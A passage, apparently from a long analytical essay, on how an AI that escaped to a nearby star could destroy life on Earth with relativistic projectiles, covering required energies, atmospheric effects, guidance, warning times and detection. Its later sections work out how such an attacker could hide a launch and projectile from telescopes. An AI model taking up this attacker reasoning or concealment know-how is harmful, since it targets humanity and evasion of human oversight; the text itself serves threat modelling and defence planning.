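where G is the gravitational constant and R the radius. With the Earth's mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kg and escape velocity of 11.2 km per second, U is about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The true figure is roughly a tenth higher, because the Earth's dense core makes it harder to pull apart.

The table compares these levels of damage. The masses are calculated as if all of the kinetic energy did damage, which understates the mass an attacker would need. The last column shows how long a star like the Sun takes to radiate the same energy in all directions.

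| Damage | Energy in joules | Mass at 0.5c | Mass at 0.9c | Output of a Sun-like star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than any disaster in human history | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 30 tonnes | 3.6 tonnes | 1 microsecond |
| Chicxulub, from Collins and colleagues' simulation | 4.9 × 10²³ | 35,000 tonnes | 4,200 tonnes | 1.3 milliseconds |
| Chicxulub, highest estimate | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 million tonnes | 500,000 tonnes | 0.15 seconds |
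| Salotti's reference for human extinction | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 34 million tonnes | 4 million tonnes | 1.2 seconds |
| Heating the oceans by 100 °C | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 40 million tonnes | 4.8 million tonnes | 1.5 seconds |
| Turning the oceans to steam | 5 × 10²⁷ | 360 million tonnes | 43 million tonnes | 13 seconds |
| Unbinding the Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 16 trillion tonnes | 1.9 trillion tonnes | 6.7 days |

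Salotti's reference corresponds to about 4,000 standard projectiles, or a single iron cube 80 metres on each side at 0.9c. An AI that could launch one standard projectile a year would already have doubled its power supply 48 times, so it could probably manage the roughly twelve further doublings needed to launch 4,000 a year. Unbinding the Earth would take an iron cube about six kilometres on a side, and a launcher with an efficiency of 1% would use the star's entire output for nearly two years to launch it. An attacker that only wanted to kill the inhabitants would have no reason to do this, since killing them takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy.

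### A body that behaves like a beam

The damage depends on where the energy ends up. If all the standard projectile's energy were spread evenly through the oceans, it would warm them by 0.02 °C, whereas the same energy would warm the atmosphere by about 22 °C. What happens to the projectile in the last few hundred microseconds before it would reach the ground therefore matters a great deal.

Physicists measure the energy of single particles in electronvolts. It takes a few electronvolts to break a bond between atoms in a metal, and about eight million to remove a proton or neutron from a nucleus. In a projectile moving at 0.9c, each proton and neutron has 1.2 billion electronvolts of kinetic energy. When the projectile hits the air, the strength of its material is therefore irrelevant, and even its nuclei break up. It acts more like a very dense burst of particles from an accelerator than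 like a bullet.

A fast spacecraft hitting the thin gas between the stars undergoes the same kind of collisions as a projectile hitting the atmosphere. Semyonov (2020), in *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight*, calculates that above 0.5c each hydrogen atom in this gas hits the spacecraft with over 100 million electronvolts. A material shield against these atoms would need tens of centimetres of iron or several metres of water. The Earth's atmosphere has the same mass per square metre as ten metres of water, so it would stop most of a projectile that arrived as a thin spray of nuclei.

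The collisions also create new particles, including pions, which are short-lived and form when protons collide hard enough. Yurtsever and Wilkinson put the threshold for making pions at a Lorentz factor of 1.3. They give the matching speed as 0.69c, although 1.3 corresponds to 0.64c. The standard projectile is much faster than either. Neutral pions turn into gamma rays almost at once, and charged ones decay into muons, some of which can reach the ground. Cosmic rays constantly set off similar showers of particles in the air, but each shower starts from a single proton or nucleus.

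Siraj and Loeb (2020), in *Observational Signatures of Sub-Relativistic Meteors*, modelled solid bodies with radii from 1 mm to 10 cm that enter the atmosphere at 0.1c. If air nuclei can pass through a body, it breaks up and scatters at once. If they stop inside it, and the body is large compared with the distance an air molecule travels between collisions, the air behaves as a fluid and forms a shock wave. By their formula, air nuclei penetrate about half a millimetre into a solid at 0.1c and 6.6 cm at 0.45c, the top of the formula's range. In the model, at least 96% of the energy went into the shock wave and at most 4% came out as light.

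The standard projectile would almost certainly not hold together on its way through the atmosphere. At a height of 50 km, where the air is about a thousandth as dense as at sea level, the pressure on its front would already be about 4 × 10¹⁴ pascals, a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Earth. The air would also heat it. The projectile is about five metres thick, so air nuclei would stop in its front layer, and less than a tenth of a gram of air at 0.9c carries enough energy to vaporise 1,000 tonnes of iron. If the projectile did hold together, it would sweep up about 260 tonnes of air, a quarter of its own mass, and most of the energy would reach the ground.

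The resulting plasma has little time to spread, because it crosses the lowest 10 km of the atmosphere in 37 microseconds. But if it widens from five metres to about ten, it meets a mass of air equal to its own before it reaches the ground and loses a large share of its speed. To spread that far in time, its edges would have to move sideways at only about 65 km per second, a tiny fraction of its forward speed. The most likely result is an explosion that starts in the air and is much wider than the atmosphere is deep. Part of the energy would strike the ground and part would escape to space. The explosion might dig a smaller crater and throw up less rock than an asteroid of the same energy, which would weaken the mechanism that did much of the killing at Chicxulub.

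### One slug or a cloud

An attacker could flatten more ground by splitting the same mass into smaller projectiles, because the area a blast flattens grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy. A thousand one-tonne projectiles, each with 28,000 megatons of energy, would flatten about ten times as much ground as one 1,000-tonne slug. A one-tonne iron cube is about half a metre on a side and would meet its own mass in air about 8 km up, so it would explode in the air rather than form a crater. Pieces that are too small lose the advantage because they stop too high up. By Siraj and Loeb's formula, a stony body with a radius of 10 cm meets its own mass in air at 24 km, and one with a radius of 1 mm at about 60 km.

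The far end of this scale is a cloud of dust or gas as wide as the Earth. A thousand tonnes spread over the Earth's disc is less than a hundredth of a milligram per square metre. At 0.9c this still delivers about 900 million joules to each square metre, as much as overhead sunlight delivers in nearly eight days. If the top fifth of the atmosphere absorbed all of that energy, the air there would warm by more than 400 °C.

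The cloud would heat the sky over the half of the Earth that faced it. Something similar may have happened after the Chicxulub impact. According to the planetary physicist Jay Melosh in Popular Science, hot debris rained back all round the Earth and set forests on fire, and the dinosaurs "probably broiled to death". The cloud would not need to make a crater to heat the sky. A slug would do far more damage near one place, but its first blast might leave distant regions untouched. No source has calculated which would kill more people.

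### Beyond the reach of experiments

Accelerators have thoroughly tested collisions between individual nuclei at these energies, but not the impact of tonnes of matter at once. One beam of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator in the world, stores a few hundred million joules, about the kinetic energy of three millionths of a gram of matter at 0.9c.

The simulations do not cover the standard projectile's speed and energy. Collins and colleagues, like Citron and Stewart, modelled impacts at a few tens of kilometres per second, where a solid body digs into rock. Siraj and Loeb modelled speeds up to 30,000 km per second, but their largest body weighs about 13 kg and has an energy of 1.4 megatons. The standard projectile is nine times as fast and has some 20 million times the energy. Siraj and Loeb's model also treats the air as a fluid and sets in advance how much energy the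 body deposits at each height, so it cannot show how a shower of pions and gamma rays would carry energy ahead of the shock.

This leaves several large effects unmeasured, including how much energy would escape to space as light and gamma rays, and how much soot and dust the explosion would raise. The amount of soot and dust probably determines how long the cold and dark would last. The electromagnetic pulse is also uncertain. In Siraj and Loeb's model, its share of the energy shrinks from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a body with a radius of 1 mm to 2 × 10⁻⁹ for one of 10 cm, but no one has shown that this trend continues up to a body of 1,000 tonnes.

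The effect on the ozone layer may be the most important of these unknowns for people far from the impact. Sloan and colleagues note that radiation from a supernova or a gamma-ray burst, a brief and very bright jet of radiation from a dying star, could strip away the ozone and expose life on land to deadly radiation. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy (2026)* adds that researchers who disagree about whether such bursts can sterilise a planet still agree that the knock-on effects of a reasonably close burst on the atmosphere and ecosystems would be deadlier than the burst itself. A relativistic projectile would send much of its energy through the air as the same kinds of radiation, and would break up nitrogen molecules to form oxides that destroy ozone. It might therefore kill through ozone loss at an energy far below Salotti's reference, but nobody has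 simulated this.

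## Crossing interstellar space and hitting the Earth

Interstellar space is a very good vacuum, but a projectile crossing light-years of it still hits some gas and dust. *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman, 2022) gives the density of interstellar gas as about 0.2 protons per cubic centimetre. At that density, the 25-square-metre front of the standard projectile sweeps up about one gram of gas in ten light-years, plus about ten milligrams of dust. At 0.9c, the gas hits with a total energy of 31 kilotons, spread over the whole flight.

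### Gas and dust

To a fast spacecraft, interstellar gas is a beam of particles that come from almost straight ahead with nearly equal energies. Lubin and colleagues calculate that at 0.2c each proton hits with 19 million electronvolts and goes 2.2 mm into silicon. Because the particles travel in nearly the same direction, a raised rim 0.1 mm high would shelter a disc 10 cm across. At 0.9c, a proton would pass through a gram-scale craft and its electronics, but the front of a solid slug would shield delicate parts at the back.

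The beam also heats the front surface. *The Interaction of Relativistic Spacecrafts with the Interstellar Medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for the temperature at which a surface radiates heat as fast as the gas supplies it. In gas of this density, the formula gives about −100 °C at 0.2c. At 0.9c, the beam delivers about 34 kilowatts per square metre, 25 times the strength of sunlight at the Earth, and the surface settles at about 600 °C. Iron melts at 1,538 °C, so the slug would stay solid unless it crossed a cloud ten to twenty times denser than the gas near the Sun.

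Dust does more damage than gas because a grain delivers billions of atoms to one spot. In the model of Hoang and colleagues, each grain heats a narrow cylinder of material until it evaporates, leaving a crater much wider than the grain. At 0.2c, dust removes about 0.5 mm from the front of the craft after it has passed through 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre. The path to Alpha Centauri may contain three times that number.

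The depth of the lost layer depends on how much dust is in the path and how much energy each grain has, not on the size of the craft. Over ten light-years at 0.9c, the slug meets about six times as much dust as in that example, and each kilogram of dust hits with 63 times the energy. Simple scaling gives a loss of about 20 cm. That is 4% of the standard projectile's length, but it would destroy any iron cube lighter than about 60 kg. The true loss may be smaller, because at 0.9c the grains' nuclei would go deep into the metal and much of the heat would stay there. The model of Hoang and colleagues stops at 0.5c, and according to Lubin's roadmap, existing dust accelerators only reach about 100 km per second, so nobody has tested any of this.

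A single large grain can also destroy a small craft. Hoang and colleagues find that a grain of 15 micrometres would vaporise a one-gram craft at 0.2c. They put the chance of meeting one on the way to Alpha Centauri at about 10⁻⁵⁰ under a standard model of interstellar dust, but measurements near the Sun suggest that large grains are much more common than the model predicts. At 0.9c, such a grain would hit the standard projectile of 1,000 tonnes of iron with the energy of about a kilogram of TNT, which would do it little damage.

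The solar system contains bigger grains. Lubin gives an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per cubic metre for grains larger than 200 micrometres. At that limit, the slug would hit about 190 of them in its last 50 AU, each releasing at least as much energy as a third of a tonne of TNT. A one-millimetre grain would release as much as about 40 tonnes and might crack the slug. The pieces would still hit the Earth unless they flew apart at more than about 230 metres per second, because they would have less than eight hours to spread.

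### How magnetic fields bend the path

As particles hit the front of a craft, they knock electrons out of it and leave it positively charged. The charge grows until the voltage is too high for more electrons to escape. Magnetic fields between the stars then push the charged craft sideways, as Hoang and Loeb (2017), in *Electromagnetic Forces on a Relativistic Spacecraft in the Interstellar Medium*, describe. A craft of mass M and charge Q in a field B follows an arc of radius

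R = γMv/(QB),

and after a distance D it is off course by about D²/R. For a one-gram craft at 0.2c, Hoang and Loeb calculate a miss of 0.1 to 0.3 AU at Alpha Centauri. Even the smaller figure is twice the distance between the planet Proxima b and its star.

A maximally charged craft would follow an arc with a radius of about 490 light-years, which would take it some 2,500 AU off course by Alpha Centauri. Hoang and colleagues had called the effect negligible a year earlier because even this arc would be so gentle.

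A heavy projectile's path bends much less because mass grows faster with size than charge does. The estimates below assume that the slug charges to between 0.7 and 4.4 million volts, the range that Hoang and Loeb's reasoning gives at 0.9c. They also assume that the magnetic field is three millionths of a gauss along the whole path, which is Hoang and Loeb's value for the local field.

| | One-gram needle, 0.2c, to Alpha Centauri | One-tonne iron cube, 0.9c, 10 light-years | Standard projectile |
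|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 cm | 50 cm | 5 m |
| Layer lost to dust | 0.5 to 1.5 mm | about 20 cm | about 20 cm |
| Magnetic deflection | about 15 million km | 100,000 to 650,000 km | 500 to 3,000 km |
| Delay from gas drag | up to 2 hours | about 1 second | less than 0.1 seconds |

Magnetic fields alone would not make the standard projectile miss, because they would deflect it by less than the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. They would make a one-tonne projectile miss unless it could steer. The two-hour delay comes from Hoang and Loeb, but the slowing they quote, about two parts in a million over 20 years, would cause a delay of only about 25 minutes.

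Because the charge collects at the front of a small craft, the magnetic field also twists it. A needle-shaped craft swings back and forth about every half hour, which exposes its side to the dust. Hoang and Loeb suggest spinning the craft around its long axis or controlling its charge with an electron gun. A cube exposes much the same area whichever way it turns, but it would still have to hold steady to use its sensors and thrusters.

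The gravity of unseen objects is a smaller problem. A stray planet as heavy as Jupiter, halfway along the path and 1 AU from it, would shift the point of arrival by one or two thousand kilometres.

### Aiming from ten light-years

From ten light-years away, the Earth's radius spans 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ radians, which makes the planet look as wide as a large coin seen from almost halfway to the Moon. To hit it without steering, the projectile, launched at 270,000 km per second, must have a sideways speed correct to within 1.8 centimetres per second.

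The timing must be just as precise. The Earth moves its own diameter in about seven minutes, and the flight takes 11.1 years, so the projectile's speed must be accurate to about one part in a million, or roughly 300 metres per second. The AI must also know its distance from the Sun to better than 1 AU in 630,000. The exact tolerance depends on the season and on how the Sun moves relative to the AI's star.

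The Earth's predictable orbit would help the attacker. The AI would have left with precise tables of the orbit, including the monthly wobble of about 4,700 km that the Moon causes, and would need to forecast only 21 orbits ahead.

Astronomers who want to send probes the other way know much less about their target. In *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System*, Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues (2026) plan a flight to Proxima b, which requires predicting the planet's position 25 years, or 831 orbits, ahead. Nobody can yet say where on its orbit the planet will be by then. Uncertainty in the star's sideways motion alone adds an error of about 260,000 km, and the star's distance is uncertain by 17 AU.

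The AI would be most uncertain about the Sun's position and motion relative to its own star. If it could measure the Sun's motion only as well as today's best survey measures Proxima's, an unguided projectile would miss by about 500,000 km, or 80 Earth radii. The AI could probably do better, because it would have flown the route itself and could have timed signals and observed stars from both ends. Eubanks and colleagues expect a first mission to Proxima to reduce errors in the distances of some pulsars, stars that astronomers use as clocks, by a factor of up to 100,000.

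Still, the launcher would add its own errors, and an AI could not check a shot until years after firing it. A projectile that can correct its course can be launched much less precisely.

### Steering on the way in

A projectile needs a sideways speed of x/t to shift its point of arrival by a distance x in the remaining time t. The table shows this speed for a miss of one Earth radius and for the 500,000 km miss.

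| Time to impact | Distance from the Earth | To move by one Earth radius | To move by 500,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 light-years | 0.2 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 1 month | 4,700 AU | 2.4 m/s | 190 m/s |
| 1 day | 156 AU | 74 m/s | 5.8 km/s |
| 1 hour | 6.5 AU | 1.8 km/s | 140 km/s |

These are speeds as seen from the Earth. The projectile's thrusters have to supply 2.3 times as much, because its clock runs slow by that factor. With an ion engine that expels gas at 30 km per second, the large correction would take about 1.2 tonnes of propellant if made a year before impact, and more than a third of the projectile's mass if made on the last day. Correcting early therefore saves propellant, but the sensors have to be good enough to detect the error by then.

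Eubanks and colleagues estimate that a few hundred star sightings would fix a probe's position only to within about ten million km, so the projectile would also have to sight the Sun and calculate the Earth's position from its known orbit. They expect a single small camera to measure angles to 0.4 arcseconds, and a four-metre array of such cameras to be about 20 times more precise, measuring to about 10⁻⁷ radians. The position error is then about 10⁻⁷ times the remaining distance. The time left is also proportional to that distance, so the sideways speed needed to correct the error is always about 10⁻⁷ × 0.9c, or 26 metres per second. The error falls below the Earth's radius at about 440 AU, just under three days before impact, and ordinary rocket thrusters could make the last correction there.

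A forward-looking camera also faces the beam. Even at 0.2c, Eubanks and colleagues doubt that forward-facing instruments would survive more than a few months. At 0.9c the gas delivers more than 600 times as much power, so an attacker would have to keep the camera behind the slug and expose it, or a mirror, only for short periods near the end of the trip.

Small craft can steer in ways that a slug can't. Lubin proposes photon thrusters, which push by emitting light, to keep a wafer-sized probe pointed the right way after dust hits it. They produce 3.3 billionths of a newton per watt, so the standard projectile would need about four gigawatts to make its large correction over a month. The probes of Eubanks and colleagues steer with movable tabs that use the drag of interstellar gas, but the gas slows the slug about a million times less than it slows one of their probes.

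### The Proxima swarm and the value of numbers

An attacker could make up for poor aim by launching more projectiles. The 2026 study gives the most detailed plan for a fleet of fast interstellar craft. A laser would launch 1,000 probes of 3.6 grams each at 0.2c, over six days to a month. Each probe would fly slightly faster than the one before it, catch up, and then turn its broad side into the interstellar gas to slow to the same speed. The probes would form a swarm about 100,000 km across in less than three years and travel edge-on, behind a protective rim, for most of the 21-year flight.

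Eubanks and colleagues assume that they will lose 70% of the probes and have 300 left after the encounter with Proxima. They do not calculate the 70% from dust collisions, and it also includes failed launches, damage near the star and probes that leave the swarm to send data home or to look ahead. Eubanks, Blase and colleagues (2023) had earlier argued in *Swarming Proxima Centauri* that a swarm could tolerate heavy losses to dust.

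Aiming works in a similar way. The probes would be spread widely enough that some should pass close to the planet, rather than each being sent to an exact point. About a week before arrival, three probes would point their cameras forward and send the images to the rest. According to the website Centauri Dreams, the team is also considering an earlier mission to determine the planet's position precisely.

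The probes themselves would make poor weapons. A reader of Centauri Dreams worked out that each would hit with about 1.5 kilotons of energy, and noted that meteors that powerful regularly strike the Earth's atmosphere.

The swarm's geometry gives a rough estimate of how many heavier projectiles an attacker would need if its aim were poor. The Earth would fill 1.6% of a circle 100,000 km across, so about one in 60 projectiles scattered evenly over it would hit. If 70% were also lost on the way, an attacker would need about 600 launches for a 95% chance of at least one hit, and its power supply would have to double nine more times than for a single launch. With errors of up to 500,000 km in every direction, only one projectile in 6,000 would hit even if none were lost. Heavy slugs should survive the flight far better than gram-scale probes, so better guidance would probably reduce the number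 of launches needed more than extra armour would.

Guidance also changes how an attacker could spread the damage. A thousand one-tonne cubes flying separately from the start would each lose about 40% of their length to dust, and each would need its own sensors and thrusters. If they travelled as one slug and separated a month before impact, each would lose only a millimetre or two after that, and sideways speeds of up to 2.4 metres per second would spread them across the whole face of the Earth. A dust cloud as wide as the planet could not cross ten light-years, but a slug that broke up on the last day could produce one if its fragments flew apart at about 74 metres per second.

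## How much warning the Earth would have

Astronomers could not know about a launch until its light arrived, and a projectile at 0.9c follows close behind its own light. Suppose that an attack first becomes visible at a distance d. The light needs a time of d/c to reach the Earth and the projectile needs d/v, so the warning time is

W = d/v − d/c = (d/c)(c/v − 1).

The second bracket is 1 at half the speed of light, 0.11 at 0.9c and 0.01 at 0.99c. When light from the launch reaches the Earth, a projectile at 0.9c has travelled nine tenths of the way. Anyone who could follow the standard projectile by telescope would see its whole 11.1-year flight in 1.1 years. It would seem to approach at nine times the speed of light, because light from each later point in the flight has less distance to travel.

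| Where the attack first becomes visible | Warning at 0.5c | At 0.9c | At 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, 10 light-years away | 10 years | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| At launch, 4.24 light-years away | 4.2 years | 172 days | 16 days |
| 100 AU | 14 hours | 1.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 AU | 1.4 hours | 9 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 AU | 8 minutes | 55 seconds | 5 seconds |

The table shows why an attacker might use more energy to go faster. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c hardly shortens the flight, but it cuts the warning of a launch ten light-years away from thirteen months to about five weeks.

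Wiblin, retelling the argument about a war with Andromeda, says the Milky Way would have up to 250,000 years of warning if it spotted the launch of a projectile travelling at 0.9c. The formula gives about 278,000 years. His figure is the projectile's remaining distance in light-years when its launch becomes visible, and covering that distance at 0.9c takes about 278,000 years.

The formula also assumes that the projectile starts at full speed. If a laser takes a year to accelerate it, the first light from the launch leaves while the projectile is barely moving, and the warning from ten light-years rises to about 1.4 years. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated it at a million times the Earth's gravity would take about a minute, which would add almost no warning. An attack by laser beam would give no warning, because no light from the attack could arrive before the beam.

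### Seeing the launch

Only a sighting of the launch would give the Earth months or years of warning, so it matters how likely one is. Benford and Benford (2016), in *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable*, surveyed 20 designs for pushing spacecraft with beams of microwaves or light. For a starship at 0.5c, they list a 100-terawatt beam that runs for years and spreads by only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ radians. They write that someone inside the beam would see it as a source shining with 10³⁸ watts in every direction. Their formula gives 3 × 10³⁶ watts for that power and beam width, which is still the output of eight billion Suns.

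The Earth would probably not be inside the laser beam that pushes the craft. The laser has to push the craft towards the place where the Earth will be when the craft arrives, and the light passes through that place before the Earth gets there. Benford and Benford conclude that people in the target system generally could not see the beam.

The laser light reaches the solar system 1.1 years before the standard projectile. Benford and Benford take 20 km per second as a typical speed of one nearby star relative to another. If the Sun moves sideways at that speed as seen from the AI's star, it is still 4.7 AU short of the meeting point when the light goes by, so the beam would pass about as far from the Sun as Jupiter is. At ten light-years, the beam from a laser array 1,000 km wide would be only about 200 km across, and a telescope would have to be inside it to detect it.

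Astronomers have looked for lasers near other stars, but their limits hold only for beams that point at the Earth. Marcy (2022), in *A search for optical laser emission from Alpha Centauri AB*, checked 15,362 spectra from 2004 to 2018 and found no laser light. Near Alpha Centauri B, the search would have detected a laser of 1.4 to 5.4 megawatts, depending on its colour, sent through a ten-metre telescope. *A Search for Optical Laser Emission from Proxima Centauri* (2021) reports no steady or pulsed laser light either. *A Search for Laser Emission with Megawatt Thresholds from 5600 FGKM Stars* (2017) had detection thresholds between 3 kilowatts and 13 megawatts and also found nothing. The AI's launch laser would be at least hundreds of millions of times as powerful, so a search like these would be very unlikely to miss it if it pointed at the Earth, but a beam 4.7 AU off target could leave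 no mark in the spectra.

Waste heat is harder to aim. A launcher that draws 4 × 10¹⁷ watts for a year gives off about as much heat as a planet that receives twice the Earth's sunlight. It would be a billion times fainter than a Sun-like star beside it, and no present telescope could separate the two. A gun would be easier to notice. If it wasted 99% of its energy and released the heat during the minute of firing, it would add about one part in 2,000 to the output of a Sun-like star, which is about six times as much as an Earth-sized planet dims such a star when it crosses it. A telescope that was measuring the star at that minute might record the flash, unless the AI stored the heat and released it slowly.

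The AI's industry could also reveal its presence years before the launch. *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems* (2015) considers cargo craft that lasers push from one planet to another. Some of the light spills past the sail, and while a planet lines up with the beam and the Earth, the spilled light can reach a noticeable fraction of the star's brightness. Benford and Benford report an estimated chance of about 1% per alignment of detecting it with a telescope that watches continuously. A system has about ten alignments in five years, so watching one star for that long would give about a 10% chance of detection. Those odds would be poor for a search among thousands of stars, but much better if humans knew which star the AI had gone to and could watch it for decades.

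### Heat on the way in

A projectile that nobody saw leave would still be warm. Interstellar gas delivers about 850 kilowatts in total to the standard projectile, keeping its front near 600 °C.

*Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (Hoang and Loeb, 2020) calculates how far away the James Webb Space Telescope could detect this glow from objects moving at a tenth of the speed of light or faster. At 1 AU it could detect anything larger than 50 cm, and at 10 AU anything larger than 100 m. For 100 AU, the paper gives two different minimum sizes, about 100 m in the abstract and about 400 m in the results section.

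All of these figures assume an exposure of nearly three hours. That is short enough at 0.1c, since an object at 100 AU is still five days from the Earth when its light arrives. At 0.9c, an object that becomes detectable at 100 AU hits the Earth a little more than halfway through the exposure.

Korhonen roughly calculated that sensors as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's might detect the infrared glow of a craft like Daedalus, travelling at 0.12c, at 10 to 20 AU. He put the warning at 12 to 24 hours, but that is the craft's flight time. The light takes 1.4 to 2.8 hours to cover the same distance, so the actual warning would be about 10 to 20 hours. A projectile at 0.9c that became visible at the same distance would give 9 to 18 minutes of warning.

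Neither calculation allows for what happens to the glow near the speed of light. Light from an approaching source shifts to shorter wavelengths by a factor of

√((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)),

which is 4.4 at 0.9c. A surface at 600 °C therefore looks like one at about 3,500 °C. It shines partly in visible light, and most of that light goes forward, towards the Earth. Simple arithmetic then puts the five-metre slug within reach of a three-hour Webb exposure at about 300 AU, almost five hours before impact. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which uses much shorter exposures, could detect it at about 30 AU, half an hour before impact.

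These distances apply to a dark patch of sky, but the projectile would appear close to the star it came from, because an object on a collision course keeps the same bearing as it approaches. At 0.9c it would stay within about four arcseconds of the star (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A Sun-like star ten light-years away would be about ten billion times brighter than the projectile at 100 AU. Picking out the projectile would be about as hard as photographing an Earth-like planet beside its star, which no telescope has done.

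A telescope far from the Earth could avoid the glare, but nobody has a large one that far out. From 30 AU to one side, a projectile 300 AU away would appear about six degrees from the AI's star.

### Fainter signals

Yurtsever and Wilkinson describe a signal that does not depend on how the projectile was launched. Space contains microwave photons left over from the early universe, about 412 per cubic centimetre, with a temperature of 2.73 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). A surface moving at 0.9c reflects the photons ahead of it at 19 times their original frequency, so they look like the glow of an object at about 52 kelvin. At 0.99c, the apparent temperature is about 540 kelvin.

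In Yurtsever and Wilkinson's main examples, the observer is about 1.4 light-years to one side of the craft's path. As the craft passes, the signal's apparent temperature drops quickly while the signal quickly brightens, a combination that they think no natural source would produce. The effect is strong at 0.95c and 0.99c but much weaker at 0.64c. A projectile heading for the Earth would not pass by, so the apparent temperature would stay the same and astronomers would only see the signal get brighter. Yurtsever and Wilkinson do not say how far away the signal would be detectable. For the standard projectile, the signal would be about thirty million times fainter than the heat glow, so astronomers would detect the heat glow first.

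Collisions with gas also produce more energetic light. Lubin and colleagues note that protons and electrons from the gas give off photons as they slow down in a craft's shield. At 0.9c, pions from the collisions would also produce gamma rays. But the energy for all this light comes from the same 850 kilowatts, and the iron would absorb most of the light.

Dust grains would cause separate flashes. The slug could hit about 190 large grains in its last 50 AU, and the light would reach the Earth during the final 46 minutes before impact, at about four flashes a minute. Much of the energy would go deep into the metal, and nobody has calculated how much light would escape.

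Several proposed ways of detecting a spacecraft would not work for a projectile that never brakes, because it needs no magnetic sail. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites a 1995 finding that a starship's most detectable emission would be low-frequency radio waves from such a sail. According to *Novel Technosignatures* (2020), a magnetic field moving through interstellar gas could also make a shock wave that glows in anything from visible light to X-rays, though it would be fainter than the similar shocks around fast neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars. These signals would be more useful for finding out when the escaped AI reached its new star and slowed down.

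Vidal and colleagues also discuss trails that a craft might leave in interstellar gas. A slug that sweeps up one gram of gas in ten light-years would leave almost no trail.

Starlight reflected off a laser sail would be too faint to give useful warning. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (2012) considers a perfect mirror 1,000 km in radius, one AU from the star Pollux. Seen from the Earth, it would have a magnitude of 26, fainter than Rubin can detect in a single visit. If it moved towards the Earth at 0.25c, it would brighten to 23.8, because motion towards the observer strengthens the reflected light. According to the paper, detection would be good only for ships that come straight at the Earth. The 12 km wide sail that could launch the standard projectile has about 28,000 times less area than that mirror, and the AI could discard the sail after the launch.

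Gravitational waves are ripples in space that accelerating masses produce, and nothing can block them. Sellers, Bobrick and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Searching for Intelligent Life in Gravitational Wave Signals Part I* that, from 33,000 to 330,000 light-years away, the LIGO detectors in the United States could pick up a craft as heavy as Jupiter that accelerated to 0.3c. They could pick up one as heavy as the Moon from 3 to 33 light-years away. The signal's strength is proportional to the mass and to the square of the speed, and inversely proportional to the distance. By the same relation, LIGO would have to be within about a hundred metres of the launch to detect the standard projectile. Planned detectors that are a hundred times more sensitive would have to be within ten kilometres.

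### What present telescopes would catch

Existing surveys look for slow objects that reflect sunlight. In *Discovering Numerous Interstellar Objects with A Dedicated Space Telescope*, Loeb (2025) expects the Rubin Observatory to detect interstellar objects about 100 m across within about 2 AU. That gives weeks or months of notice for a rock moving at tens of kilometres per second, but less than two minutes for an object moving at 0.9c. The review *Interstellar Objects* (2023) cites a simulation in which Rubin finds one or two interstellar objects a year. It adds that NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope NASA is developing to find dangerous asteroids, may also detect some and could measure their heat. Heat is the right thing to look for, but an asteroid survey tracks objects that take days to cross its field of view.

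Surveys could also miss an attack because of how they process their images. Hoang and Loeb point out that most surveys discard anything that moves too fast across the sky, which would include a fast craft passing to one side of the Earth. A projectile on course for the Earth would hardly move across the sky, so software that recognises asteroids by their motion would treat it as a faint variable star, if it could separate it from the AI's star at all. The slug would be bright enough to detect for only half an hour, and Rubin returns to the same part of the sky only every few nights.

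Searches for alien lasers come closer to what defenders would need, but they target other parts of the sky. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025) describes a network of 0.4-metre telescopes that repeatedly photographs Andromeda and the two Magellanic Clouds for laser pulses. The survey team calculates that it could detect lasers in those galaxies weaker than ones humans could build this century, if they were aimed at us. Pointing such a network at a nearby star would be cheap and might reveal a careless launch, but the network could not detect a beam that missed the solar system's inner planets by several AU.

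With today's instruments, the Earth would most likely get no warning of the standard projectile. A permanent watch on the AI's star, with some telescopes tens of AU from the Earth, might provide a few hours of warning. A longer warning would require seeing the launch. Whether a few hours are enough depends on the defences already in place.

### What an attacker could hide

Some precautions would take the AI almost no effort. It could choose a time of year when the projectile would come from a direction near the Sun, where telescopes have difficulty observing. Webb has to keep its sunshield turned towards the Sun, so it can observe a star near the plane of the Earth's orbit for only about a hundred days a year. The AI could also build its launcher far from its star and attack from a direction that nobody was watching, although the star's glare would then no longer hide the projectile.

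A long, thin projectile would be harder to detect. A 1,000-tonne iron rod one metre wide would be about 127 m long and would meet 25 times less gas than the cube, so Webb could detect it only at about 60 AU, less than an hour before impact. The rod would have to fly point first all the way, which is difficult because magnetic fields twist a long, charged craft.

The attacker could also cool the front of the projectile and radiate the heat from the back, where the motion would shift it to longer wavelengths and send most of it away from the Earth. With the front at room temperature, the glow would be about 80 times weaker. But the gas would still deliver 34 kilowatts per square metre to the front, and the cooling system would have to run for the 4.8 years that pass on board.

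Hiding the base would take a much larger effort. The base would need radiators with about the area of a disc 33,000 km across to shed 4 × 10¹⁷ watts at room temperature. A cold screen of that width could block the view from the Earth, because from ten light-years away the whole solar system lies in almost the same direction. The AI would have to put up the screen early and enlarge it as the industry grew, since astronomers could otherwise watch the construction from the beginning.

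An attacker would also have to choose its precautions against detection without knowing which telescopes it would face. At launch, its latest information about the Earth's telescopes would be ten years old. The defenders would have another 11 years to build more before the projectile arrived, and one new telescope in the outer solar system could be enough to see it outside the glare.

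## Stopping a projectile, and surviving one

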